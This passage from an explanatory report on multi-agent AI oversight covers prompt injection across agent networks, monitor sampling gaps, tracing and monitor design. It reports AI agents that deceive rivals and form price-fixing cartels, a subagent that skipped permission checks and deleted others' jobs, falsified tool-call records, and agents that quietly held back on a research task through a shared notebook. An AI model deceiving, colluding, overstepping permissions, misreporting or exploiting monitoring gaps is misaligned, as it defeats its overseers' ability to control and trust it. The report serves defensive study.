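Microsoft Research states that nobody could reproduce these attacks by testing agents in isolation. This claim is too strong for the first attack, because a test with one agent and one scripted attacker would be enough to reveal that the agent gives private data to a stranger. Only a test in the network could reveal that the message kept travelling without further help, and for how long. The claim fits the invisibility case much better, because nothing in the last agent's trajectory identifies the attacker.

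A few agents also began to defend themselves. One started posting warnings about suspicious content, although it was instructed only to protect its principal's data. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became one of the most popular posts. Other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before.

That is encouraging for the platform, but it makes testing harder. The attacks had made the background agents more suspicious, so a second round would have run under different conditions from the first. A tester can avoid this by restoring every agent's memory to the same saved state before each run. That is easy with four agents and a simulated bank, but much harder on a platform that people are using.

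### One agent or an organisation

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared a single agent with a group of agents on the same task, with the same model. They used ten consulting tasks and two programming tasks in which the more profitable answer tends to be the less ethical one. One consulting task was to find ways to raise a regional bank's profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending. They ran each consulting task 15 times and each programming task 50 times.

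With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations achieved more for the business than single agents did but scored worse on ethics. In the consulting tasks, ethics meant adherence to Anthropic's published constitution for its models, on a scale from 1 to 7, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher. When Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, which received perfect ethics scores, the lead was still 2.27 points. Human raters, who did not know whether a proposal came from one agent or several, also judged the organisations' proposals less ethical.

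The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, managers divided up the work, and ethical limits tended to get lost unless someone wrote them into the individual tasks. Second, agents that raised concerns by email often got no answer, and their colleagues then left them off later emails. Refusal is a safeguard when an agent works alone, but here another agent did the work instead.

A newer model closed the gap on some tasks. The table gives the single agent's lead in ethics on a scale from 0 to 1.

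| Task | Lead with Opus 4.1 | Lead with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Deciding whom to treat for sepsis | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| Recommending news articles | 0.142 | 0.142 |

On the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better than its predecessor both alone and in a group, so the gap between solo and group behaviour stayed the same. GPT-4.1 showed no general gap, partly because it scored low even alone. Shen and colleagues claim only that there are realistic cases in which one agent's good behaviour doesn't carry over to an organisation. Their evidence supports that claim, but not a fixed penalty for using groups. All the models they tested now have successors, so a firm would do better to copy the method than to rely on the numbers.

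### Rivals in a simulated market

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, current models from competing developers each run their own vending machine at the same location. This leads to price wars, according to Futurism. In a three-way contest, Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Claude Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3, TechFeed reports.

These counts may not measure harm. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of an episode in which all three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to sell for no less than $2.15, then charged $2.14 itself. It deceived its rivals, but customers were better off than if it had kept its word. Testers who care about the public should count price-fixing agreements as well as betrayals.

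TechFeed contrasts the Arena result with Anthropic's report that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Both can be true, because Anthropic compared Opus 5 with other Claude models in standard audits, while the Arena compared it with rivals in a competition for money.

A small comparison in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* comes closer to a substitution test. In the company's internal business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to cartels, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in ten. More runs would make the comparison more reliable, but long simulations are expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the single-player version covers a simulated year and many millions of tokens, and its headline score averages only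 five runs per model.

Changes in training also hint at where such behaviour comes from. Anderson reports that Anthropic traced the lies and cartels of earlier models to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents, and left this training out for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model still joined cartels, though less than its predecessors, so Anderson's statement that both behaviours disappeared is too strong for cartels.

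The Arena's models also knew they were in a simulation, according to the trade article *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. An agent that recognises a test may treat a cartel as a move in a game, or it may behave better than it would with real money. Andon Labs' co-founder doubts that models separate simulation from reality reliably enough to avoid misconduct in reality that they would commit in a simulation. If he is right, misconduct in a simulation is a serious warning. Good conduct is weaker evidence, because the agent may have recognised the test and behaved better than it otherwise would.

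A substitution test can also be distorted if agents recognise that they are being tested. If the new payer recognises that the bank is simulated and the old one doesn't, the difference in harm rates partly measures their ability to detect tests. An agent that recognises the test can also tell the others, which changes behaviour across the whole run.

### What system cards include

When a developer releases a model, it reports the model's test results in a system card. The tests of groups of agents in these cards have mostly measured ability. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic reports that a multi-agent set-up scored 86.57% on BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find information on the web. That score helps a firm decide whether to use several agents, but the test does not measure whether those agents would deceive a supplier.

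Anderson wrote in late August 2026 that Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in any system card, apart from some basic capability tests in the card for Opus 5. His count is slightly too low because it omits the BrowseComp result. But that is another test of ability, so it doesn't weaken his complaint that developers barely measure how agents are inclined to behave in groups.

His survey doesn't cover later cards, such as the one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In that card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

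## What must be recorded to follow one agent through a network?

Once the new payer handles real orders, the firm depends on its records. Each agent leaves a trajectory, but the trajectories alone don't show which researcher run led to which payment. With 10,000 purchases a month, the firm needs a way to pick out the few records that belong to one order of laptops. Engineers who run large websites solved a similar problem years ago with a method called tracing, and tools for agents now use it too.

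### One order as a tree

Tracing works by passing identifiers along with the work. When a staff request reaches the planner, the software around the planner creates a random trace identifier for all the work that follows from it. Each piece of work, called a span, also gets its own identifier. When the planner calls the researcher, the planner's software sends the trace identifier and the identifier of the planner's span. The researcher's software records the trace identifier and lists the planner's span as the parent, meaning the span that caused the researcher's work. Every span also has a start time, an end time and details such as the tool involved. Once the spans reach a common store, a program can put them in order by following the links from each span to its parent.

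The order for forty laptops would look like this:

```
Trace 7f3a
A  planner: buy forty laptops
├── B  researcher: find a supplier
│   ├── C  ask the supplier for a quotation
│   └── D  write a comparison to the file store
├── E  checker: compare the order with the plan and the list
├── F  payer: send €9,000
├── G  payer: send €9,000
├── H  payer: send €9,000
└── I  payer: send €9,000
```

The four payments share a parent, so a program can add them up and detect that €36,000 left the bank without a signature. An investigator who starts at payment F can go up to the planner and then down to the researcher and the quotation.

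Now suppose the researcher's software never received the identifiers. B has no parent, so it starts a separate trace, which also contains C and D. Every record still exists, and the firm can still read the researcher's report in the planner's trajectory. But it can't find the run that produced the report, so it can't tell whether the researcher looked at the approved list or whether the quotation contained a planted command. Worse, if the firm discovers a poisoned quotation, it can't list the orders that relied on it.

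Timestamps help only a little. Ten thousand purchases a month is about 14 an hour around the clock, so if a researcher run takes half an hour, about seven are under way at any moment. Searching for the supplier's name would narrow these down, unless several runs had considered the same supplier. If the missing record were instead the parent of the four payer runs, they would again look like four unrelated payments of €9,000.

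Even a complete tree shows only which task started which other task. The planner's decision to pay depended on both the researcher and the checker, but the tree gives each payment a single parent. For such cases, OpenTelemetry, the open-source project whose formats many companies use for tracing, lets a span link to other spans. Someone still has to decide which links to record, and no software can reliably determine which part of the input a model relied on.

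### What the standards pass along

The World Wide Web Consortium's *Trace Context* standard sets the format of the identifiers for web requests, with 32 characters for the trace and 16 for the parent. It lets a recipient discard them and start a new trace, which organisations may want to do at their own boundary.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI add a common vocabulary. They define spans for creating an agent, calling an agent and running a tool, with fields for the agent's name and identifier, the model, the conversation and the number of tokens. In late 2025 these conventions still had the status "development", so field names could change and break software that depends on them.

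The conventions make message text optional and advise against recording it by default, because it can be large and sensitive. This matters for network harms because a default trace would show that the planner called the payer at 14:20 and how many tokens the call used, but not that the planner had changed "claims to be on the approved list" to "is on the approved list".

Agents need protocols to reach tools and each other. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect agents to tools. Each MCP request has an ID that matches it to its reply, but the ID doesn't show which task caused the request. Software can put trace identifiers in a message's field for extra information if both sides support them.

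Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025 for messages between agents, gives each task an identifier and groups related tasks under a context identifier. These identifiers are enough to follow a conversation between the firm's researcher and a supplier's sales agent. But A2A deliberately treats each agent as a closed box. If the sales agent asks a third agent for a delivery date, it opens a new task with that agent, and A2A's task records don't require it to pass on the identifier of the firm's request.

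Both protocols can carry a trace but don't guarantee one. In July, *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) still called for a shared format that covers the model called, the tools used and the data accessed. OpenTelemetry already has fields for models and tools, so at least part of the problem is a lack of adoption.

### Which agent was it?

If the trace attributes a payment to "payer", that could mean the model, one particular run, or, loosely, the firm on whose behalf the run paid. An investigator needs to know all three.

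| What the identifier picks out | Example | Use after a bad payment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version of the payer's model | Find other agents that may have the same flaw |
| Instance | The run that sent €9,000 at 14:20 | Read the right trajectory and stop that run |
| Principal | The firm, and the employee who asked for the laptops | Find out who authorised the work and who answers for it |

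*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving identifiers to instances of AI systems, much as a registration number identifies one Boeing 747. Without them, people may not know whom to investigate after an incident or whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds ways to bind an agent's identity to a person or organisation that can answer for its actions.

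It is hard to tell which agent took an action when several share a credential, the key or password that software uses to prove it has permission to do something. If all four purchasing agents use one credential for the file store, every change to the approved list appears under the same name. The store also can't enforce the rule that only the researcher may edit the list, because it can't distinguish the researcher from the payer.

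If somebody duplicates a running agent whose identifier is stored in its memory, both copies will present the same identifier. The surrounding software has to assign the new copy its own identifier when the copy is made and record which run it came from. Subagents also need their own identifiers and a record of the run that created them. A subagent that inherits its parent's credential will appear in every outside log as the parent, even though it has its own instructions and reasoning and makes its own mistakes.

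The technical means to avoid this mostly exist. OAuth, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, has had an extension since 2020 that lets a temporary pass name both the party acting and the party it acts for. The pass can also list earlier parties in the chain, but only for information, and a service isn't supposed to base its decision on them. South and colleagues, in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), adapt OAuth so that a service can check the user, the agent and the delegation between them. MCP's authorisation rules forbid a tool server from forwarding the pass it received from an agent to another service, because that would obscure who is acting.

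Companies have partly done this. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* describes giving some of its agents, such as one that reviews code, a single-purpose account with only the access it needs and no human identity attached. Such accounts distinguish a payer from a researcher, but not two payer runs that use the same account, and the employee behind the request has to be recorded separately. Reid and colleagues still list identity standards for agents as a gap and say other controls depend on them. The gap is easier to close within one organisation that governs every agent and can issue all the credentials, as in the purchasing firm, than between firms.

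### What Anthropic's monitoring missed

The best public evidence on coverage comes from Anthropic, because it let an outsider test its monitoring. The Anthropic Risk Report of February 2026 described automatic monitoring of the company's own use of Claude Code, done "offline" (after the agent has acted). In February and March, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of this system to find its weaknesses.

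*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found the monitoring missed all subagent calls and didn't cover agent traffic from outside Claude Code. The subagent gap was a bug, and it meant that any work an agent delegated to a subagent dropped out of view, even if the agent wasn't trying to hide it. METR also found a flaw that could misclassify agent traffic, making a monitor much less likely to read it. METR described this flaw as very hard to notice without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure, which is a good argument for giving evaluators internal access.

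In April, Anthropic said it hoped to improve the coverage of its internal monitoring. Its August Risk Report, which covers events up to mid-July, gave sampling rates. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) summarises them.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from common agent software | Output only | All |
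| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls with real impact from common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

About half of all tokens from agent software eventually reach the monitor that reads both inputs and outputs. But the only category with full coverage goes to a monitor that reads only outputs. That monitor can see what a subagent did, but not what the other agent told it to do, unless the subagent repeats the instruction.

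A monitor with a low sampling rate can still have a good chance of reading part of a long run. If it picks calls independently at 0.2%, it has a 63% chance of reading at least one call in a run of 500. But it will probably read only one or two, which is little use if the harm is visible only when several calls are read together. The chance that it reads both of two particular calls, such as the researcher's report and the planner's instruction to the payer, is 4 in a million. Even at 25%, it would read all of a given set of four calls only 0.4% of the time.

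Monitoring a network therefore requires sampling by trace. Recording every span in a random quarter of the firm's purchases takes about as much storage as recording a random quarter of all spans, but it gives the firm 2,500 complete purchases a month to examine instead of thousands of fragments. The web standard also helps here, because its header includes a flag that indicates to the next piece of software whether the caller is recording the trace.

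In an incident described in the August report, a monitoring gap spread from an agent to its subagents. An Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started subagents that skipped permission checks, and the monitoring didn't cover them either. Anthropic found out when one subagent deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs. Anthropic believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

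Anthropic has since patched some of the flaws METR found, ai.rud.is reports, and added controls that would very likely have blocked the skipped permission checks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) announced that offline monitoring now covers most other forms of internal use of its frontier agents, and that internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate. The post doesn't mention subagent calls, so they may not be covered. In its August Risk Report, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic conceded that monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of its most sensitive computers.

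An overall monitoring percentage can hide poor coverage of the riskiest work. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI reported less than 0.1% of its internal traffic went unmonitored, yet its chain-of-thought monitors didn't run on the evaluations from which agents attacked Hugging Face. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's own cybersecurity incidents all occurred in the traffic it sampled at a rate of 0.2%.

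The purchasing firm can check its coverage against a record that its agents don't produce. If the bank lists 1,000 payments in a week and the trace store contains 940 payer spans, 60 payments were not traced. The firm can make the same comparison with the number of subagents the computing platform started. A firm that only counts alarms will miss these gaps, because an unmonitored agent sets off no alarms.

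### Records that the agent can't rewrite

Many agents can edit files, including logs. If the payer's log is in the folder where the payer works, the payer can alter it by mistake, because of a planted command, or to look more successful. Records can also disappear when the machine restarts. In METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, the transcripts were missing about 10% of agent activity because of resets and early shutdowns, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of tool calls.

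Software that the agent can't tamper with should write the record. For example, when the payer sends money, the software that forwards the request to the bank can log what it actually forwarded. It should log the request before acting on it, so that a crash leaves an unfinished entry rather than no entry. The log should also go straight to a store that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones.

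Each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so that tampering is visible. If someone later changes an entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Fingerprints reveal later changes to an entry, but not whether it was true when written. If the payer reports a payment of €900 but sends €9,000, the fingerprints will still match. The firm catches the false report by comparing the payer's transcript with the bank's statement.

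Human configuration errors can do as much damage as agents. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological risks weren't working on conversations with its data contractors, about 133 million exchanges with some 50,000 people. Somebody had set a flag that turned off both blocking and the logging of what the classifiers would have caught, so for eleven months reviewers had nothing to notice. Anthropic could examine the conversations later only because it had kept them. It found 62 suspicious ones that weren't part of its own tests and no evidence of concerning misuse.

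A commentary on the August report, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), draws two sensible lessons. The switch that disables a safeguard shouldn't also disable its log. And a firm should regularly test its monitors with a case they should catch, since a long period without alarms may mean that a monitor has stopped running. The purchasing firm could submit one obviously forged invoice a week and check that it triggers an alarm.

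An agent necessarily writes its own chain of thought. Outside software can preserve the text exactly, but it can't ensure that the text reflects how the model reached its decision. Rewarding a model partly for how its reasoning looks may make this worse by teaching it to write reasoning that looks good. Anthropic disclosed that its scoring systems had accidentally been able to see the model's reasoning in 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and between 0.2% and 2.7% for other recent models. Unlike the chain of thought, records of tool calls don't have this weakness, as long as the agent doesn't write them.

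### Messages that nobody sent

A log of messages between agents can be complete and tamper-proof and still miss how one agent influenced another. In an experiment at Anthropic, several Claude agents shared a notebook while they searched for training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model misaligned. One agent noted in its chain of thought that the task amounted to getting data past safety monitoring. It accepted that this was legitimate research, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones, and wrote this in the notebook. Later agents read it and did the same.

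The researchers were mostly watching automated scores, which stayed normal. After three days somebody noticed that progress was slow and opened the notebook. The agents hadn't messaged one another, so a log of direct messages would have been empty.

The problem was a lack of attention as much as a lack of recording, since the agent had written down its decision in plain language where anybody could read it. Thezvi suspects that process, and perhaps trust, failed more than alignment did. He argues that an agent that is going to refuse must be free to do so openly. The notebook was small and the experiment involved only a few agents. In a file store with thousands of documents, people would also need a way to find the right page.

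The firm has to record reads as well as writes. Each entry should name the agent instance, the file, the version and the time. If version 12 of the notebook contains the decision, and agents 5, 7 and 8 changed their behaviour after reading it, an investigator has a lead. Without the reads, the investigator knows which agent wrote the decision down but not which agents read it. The store also has to keep old versions, because an agent may overwrite the text that mattered.

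The approved list in the purchasing network works the same way. Suppose a researcher run adds a supplier in March while handling an order for chairs, and the payer relies on that line in June to pay for laptops. The two orders have separate traces and no parent connects them, but a record that the chair order wrote the line and the payer read it does. This record doesn't prove that the line changed what the payer did. If fifty agents read the list every day, it also produces many candidates, though investigators usually prefer that to having none.

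### What recording costs

Storing the text is rarely the expensive part for a firm of this size. If each of the four agents reads and writes 100,000 tokens per purchase, at about four bytes a token, then 10,000 purchases a month produce 16 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary phone. Screenshots, repeated copies of long documents and larger networks increase this considerably. For a bank that uses agents to take on new clients, Srikumar and Nguyen conclude that keeping and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would become impractical.

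Reading the records costs far more. METR and Redwood Research examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries from the Hugging Face attack. Their visit to OpenAI grew from two planned days to six, and the AI models that helped them read used about $400,000 worth of computation. Few firms would spend that much to investigate a failed laptop order. Tracing saves money here because a reader can use it to find the dozen records to open.

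Srikumar and Nguyen recommend recording more where the stakes are higher, so that an agent that checks loan applications gets closer attention than one that summarises meetings. This is right for single agents but risky in a network. The researcher looks like a low-stakes agent because it only reads and writes text, yet its mistakes affect the payer's bank transfers. The firm should set the level of recording for each trace, not each agent. It can hold all records of a purchase for a few hours, then keep everything if money moved and only a summary if it didn't. This takes some temporary storage and requires an unbroken trace.

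Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Thirty days may be too short for an internal investigation. Anthropic cites a Ponemon Institute report in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider. That figure is for human insiders, and a firm can preserve records as soon as it suspects something, but if a problem went unnoticed for more than 30 days, the earliest records would already be gone. The firm could keep identifiers, times, amounts and file versions for years, since they take up little space, and delete the full text sooner. It would then still know which agent passed what to whom, but not the exact wording.

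Longer retention also puts more private information in one place, where anyone who breaks into the trace store can get all of it. A purchasing trace contains suppliers' bank details and whatever staff wrote in their requests, while the bank's would contain identity documents and credit histories. Some of Anthropic's customers had chosen to have nothing retained, and ai.rud.is expects that heavily regulated ones may leave. Srikumar and Nguyen want any shared trace format to specify from the start what goes into a record, who may read it and for how long. For the purchasing firm, that could mean replacing account numbers with codes in the trace and keeping the key to those codes in a separate system that none of the four agents can log in to.

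## Can an AI monitor watch many agents at once?

Complete records are useful only if somebody reads them. At 10,000 purchases a month, the four purchasing agents produce at least 40,000 trajectories, far more than a small firm's staff can check, so another AI model usually reads them. A model can easily read that much text, but whether it detects harm between agents depends more on which records it is given together and how many false alarms the firm can investigate.

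### From a transcript to an alarm

A monitoring model is given an instruction describing what to look for and some part of an agent's record, and it returns a number. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes such a monitor by its view (which part of the record it sees), its cadence (when it gives a score) and its scoring function (how it turns the text into a number). The monitors in the paper write a few sentences of reasoning and then a suspicion score from 1 to 10. For most models, the paper uses the average of five scores, because a model can score the same text differently each time.

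The score triggers an alarm when it reaches a threshold. To set it, the firm runs the monitor on records it knows are harmless and raises the threshold until few enough of them trigger an alarm. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), for example, a monitor gave each transcript a score between 0 and 1, and METR chose the threshold at which 5% of harmless runs triggered an alarm.

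Sometimes no threshold works. If a monitor gives its highest score to a third of all harmless runs, it will either flag at least a third of them or never flag anything. One monitor that Pramod and colleagues tested couldn't get below a 63% false-positive rate on one type of attack.

### Judging the words or the action

That monitor failed because of the question it was asked. Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of an agent that works for a user and calls tools. In some, the user splits a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests, and in others a tool returns text with a planted command. The table compares four monitors by AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful transcript higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

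| What the monitor reads and judges | Split goal | Planted command |
|---|---|---|
| Everything so far; what the tasks add up to | 0.960 | 0.521 |
| Everything so far; the agent's current action | 0.952 | 0.985 |
| The agent's current message only; the action in it | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| Passages that another model call picked out | 0.953 | 0.990 |

The harmless transcripts with planted commands explain the 0.521. In these the agent refuses the command, but a monitor that reacts to alarming words flags them along with the harmful ones. A monitor that judges the agent's action can distinguish the two. The purchasing firm would still want to know that a supplier had sent a planted command, even if the researcher ignored it. That needs a separate alarm, because the right response is to block the supplier rather than stop the researcher.

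The alarm also has to come at the right time, since the firm may not get a payment back. Pramod and colleagues checked whether each monitor's first alarm fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. On split goals, the monitors that judged actions flagged 78% to 94% of harmful runs at some point, but only 33% to 50% within that window. Nearly all the mistimed alarms came too early, often at a preparatory step. An early alarm is better than a late one, but it stops work before anyone can tell whether the work is harmful. On most models, these monitors also flagged 28% to 48% of the runs in which the agent refused at the first harmful step.

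One AI model wrote all the transcripts and simulated all the tools, so the results are more useful for comparing monitors than for predicting how well a monitor will work in a real firm. The tests also allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless runs, which would mean wrongly flagging up to about 1,000 purchases a month.

### Three places to put a monitor

The simplest arrangement is one monitor per agent. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) calls this a sidecar, because the monitor runs next to its agent and checks messages on the way in and out. A sidecar on the payer can stop a payment before it reaches the bank. But like any per-agent monitor, it doesn't catch it when the planner restates the researcher's claim as fact.

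A single monitor that reads every agent's messages can detect this. If every message has to pass through the monitor, it can block a bad one, but it slows down all the others, and the whole network stops if the monitor fails. If the monitor only receives copies, it causes no delay, but the other agents may act on a bad message before it raises an alarm.

Reading everything can take a lot of compute. Suppose each of the four agents produces 100 messages of 500 tokens. A monitor that reads each message once processes 50,000 tokens per agent. If it rereads the agent's whole history whenever a new message arrives, it processes about 2.5 million, or 10 million for all four agents. A joint monitor that rereads all four histories after every message processes about 40 million. With a hundred agents, a joint monitor would process about a hundred times as many tokens as monitors that reread each agent's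 history separately. The firm can reduce the joint monitor's total for the four agents to at most 800,000 tokens by running it only before each of the four laptop payments.

Giving a monitor more text doesn't always help, either. Pramod and colleagues cite a study by Arike and colleagues in which monitors often did better when they saw less. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) found that even monitors with the full record can miss harm spread across several agents unless they examine the combined result in a form that reveals the harm. A possible compromise, in the last row of the table above, is for one model call to quote the relevant passages and another to judge only those.

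Monitoring a single well-chosen agent may also be enough. Pramod and colleagues suggest the one that hands out the work, because its trajectory contains every request it sent. In the purchasing network this is the planner, which received the researcher's cautious report and wrote the overconfident instruction to the payer. A monitor on the planner alone could compare the report with the instruction. This approach doesn't work for the two sales agents with matching prices, because there is no agent between them.

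The third arrangement uses a lightweight filter to pass suspicious cases to a judge that needs more computation. Anthropic uses this arrangement for its constitutional classifiers, which check conversations with its models for policy violations. Srikumar and Nguyen report that running a light check on all traffic, and heavier analysis only on what it flags, cut the extra computation from 23% to about 1%. Charnock and colleagues describe a similar practice in developers' internal monitoring, with lightweight monitors on most traffic and strong ones on high-risk activity.

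The weakness is that the judge never reviews what the filter lets through. A filter that checks messages one at a time will pass all four laptop payments, so the filter has to check whole traces to catch network harms. It can still be a short program rather than a model.

### The Sentinel Agents experiment

Gosmar and Dahl built a monitor for a simulated travel agency, in which a planner, a researcher and a vendor agent post their messages in a shared space. The monitor, called a "Sentinel", reads the messages and reports to a coordinator, which can isolate a misbehaving agent.

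The main test used 1,000 synthetic messages. Half were attacks: planted commands, attempts to extract data, false statements, misuse of tools and impersonation. Gosmar and Dahl deliberately made the harmless half hard to tell from attacks. Some harmless messages, for example, quote an attack to discuss it. They compared four keyword rules with two small language models that run on a laptop. They also tested a full Sentinel, which combines the rules, a model and a check for odd behaviour, and raises an alarm if any of the three does.

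| Detector | Attacks caught (of 500) | False alarms (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 130 | 50 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 419 | 57 |
| Full Sentinel with Gemma | 419 | 84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 217 | 11 |
| Full Sentinel with Qwen3 | 276 | 58 |

The rules caught only easy attacks, all of which Gemma had already caught, so adding them to Gemma only produced false alarms. Qwen3 had missed some of these attacks, so adding the rules helped it. Much of Qwen3's weakness came from its threshold. When Gosmar and Dahl chose a lower threshold using half of the messages and tested it on the other half, Qwen3's catch rate rose from 40% to 69%, while its false-positive rate rose from 1.6% to 4.1%. A firm that changes its monitoring model should therefore set the threshold again.

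In the same data, the rules would have made a poor first filter for Gemma. If Gemma had judged only the 180 messages they flagged, the pair would have raised only 23 false alarms but caught 130 attacks, 289 fewer than Gemma alone.

Gemma caught all 100 attempts to extract data but only 68 of the 100 false-statement cases. That gap is worrying for the purchasing firm, which lost its money to a false statement about a supplier. The monitor had to rely on information already in the model, which would not include a particular firm's list of approved suppliers. The firm would have to give its monitor access to that list.

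The experiment is good evidence that a small model is better than keyword rules at checking messages. It isn't evidence that one monitor can detect harm between agents, because almost every conversation in the main test consisted of a single message and Gosmar and Dahl didn't test collusion. In a smaller test with 100 longer conversations, the check for odd behaviour flagged 40 of the 50 attacks, but it also flagged all 25 harmless conversations in which somebody had a good reason to repeat a question.

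Half of the test messages were attacks, so false alarms would be a bigger problem in a network where attacks are rare. If 20 of 10,000 messages were attacks, Gemma's rates would give about 17 correct alarms and 1,100 false ones, a precision of 1.5%. Gemma also took 9.5 seconds per message on a laptop, so one laptop could check about 9,000 messages a day. This might be enough for the purchasing network if the monitor reads messages without delaying them, but few people would accept a ten-second wait before every message.

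### What the chain of thought adds

A payment to a new supplier looks the same whether the agent is doing its job or knowingly paying a fraudulent one. The agent's reasoning may reveal which it is. Charnock and colleagues report that access to the agent's reasoning raised the average catch rate in METR's tests from 52% to 80%. At those rates, the firm would catch 16 of its 20 harmful purchases a month instead of about 10.

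The gain is probably smaller for errors that pass from agent to agent. In the laptop case, a monitor that read only the payer's honest reasoning would have taken it as a sign that nothing was wrong.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for chain-of-thought monitoring to work. The model must need written reasoning for difficult tasks, the text must be readable, and it must match the computation that produced the answer. The monitor must recognise harm in the text, and must do better with the text than with the actions alone. If one condition fails, those after it don't help much.

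Several of these conditions have become less secure in 2026, according to developers' reports that Davies and Bearman reviewed. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Astra can do many more tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing any reasoning, and it has much more control over what it does write. Press reports attribute part of this to a design that lets the model reason more internally, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed that. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 has slightly more control than Mythos Preview, at least with the most effective prompt. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, but still found its reasoning legible and informative.

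A model that can control its reasoning doesn't necessarily use that ability to hide anything. Reasoning can also mislead without any intent, for example when a model settles on an answer and then writes a plausible justification. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning when it audits its models, although the more powerful ones do better. Reasoning can also be hard to read, particularly in groups of agents. When OpenAI published an account of misaligned agent activity, it printed plain-language interpretations next to the subagents' original reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original.

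Chain-of-thought monitoring still works, but how well it works now depends heavily on the model. OpenAI has said that its own system would probably have caught the Hugging Face attack if it had been running, but that system might not do as well with Astra. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three developers reports on all five conditions, and that their tests differ too much to compare directly. If the purchasing firm replaces its payer with a newer model, it should measure the monitor's catch rate again, with and without access to the reasoning. If the two rates are close, the chain of thought adds little and the firm has to rely on what the payer does.

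### One million actions a day

A large company's agents might take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Say its monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, far better than anything in the tests above. It raises 95 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so about 9% of its alarms are correct.

If a person needs ten minutes for each alarm, reviewing 1,095 alarms takes about 183 hours, or a full day's work for 23 people. This review would probably cost more than running the monitor. If the monitor reads 2,000 tokens per action at an assumed price of €1 per million tokens, it costs €2,000 a day, while the review costs about €7,300 at €40 an hour.

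A second model can filter the alarms before people review them. Suppose it keeps 95% of the correct alarms and dismisses 95% of the false ones. The reviewers now get about 90 correct alarms and 50 false ones, which takes three people instead of 23, and precision rises to 64%. However, the system misses about five more harmful actions each day. Because the second model handles only about a thousand cases, it can read much more per case, such as the whole trace.

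Human reviewers become less careful after hundreds of false alarms. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. They cite a figure that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. Alarms about agents can also be harder to judge than alarms about suspicious logins. A reviewer at a bank may have to decide whether an agent's credit decision was defensible or discriminatory, which requires knowledge of lending.

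Delaying the review of agents' activity can cost even more. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is now searching 50 petabytes of data for unauthorised activity by its agents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

### Pooling weak signals

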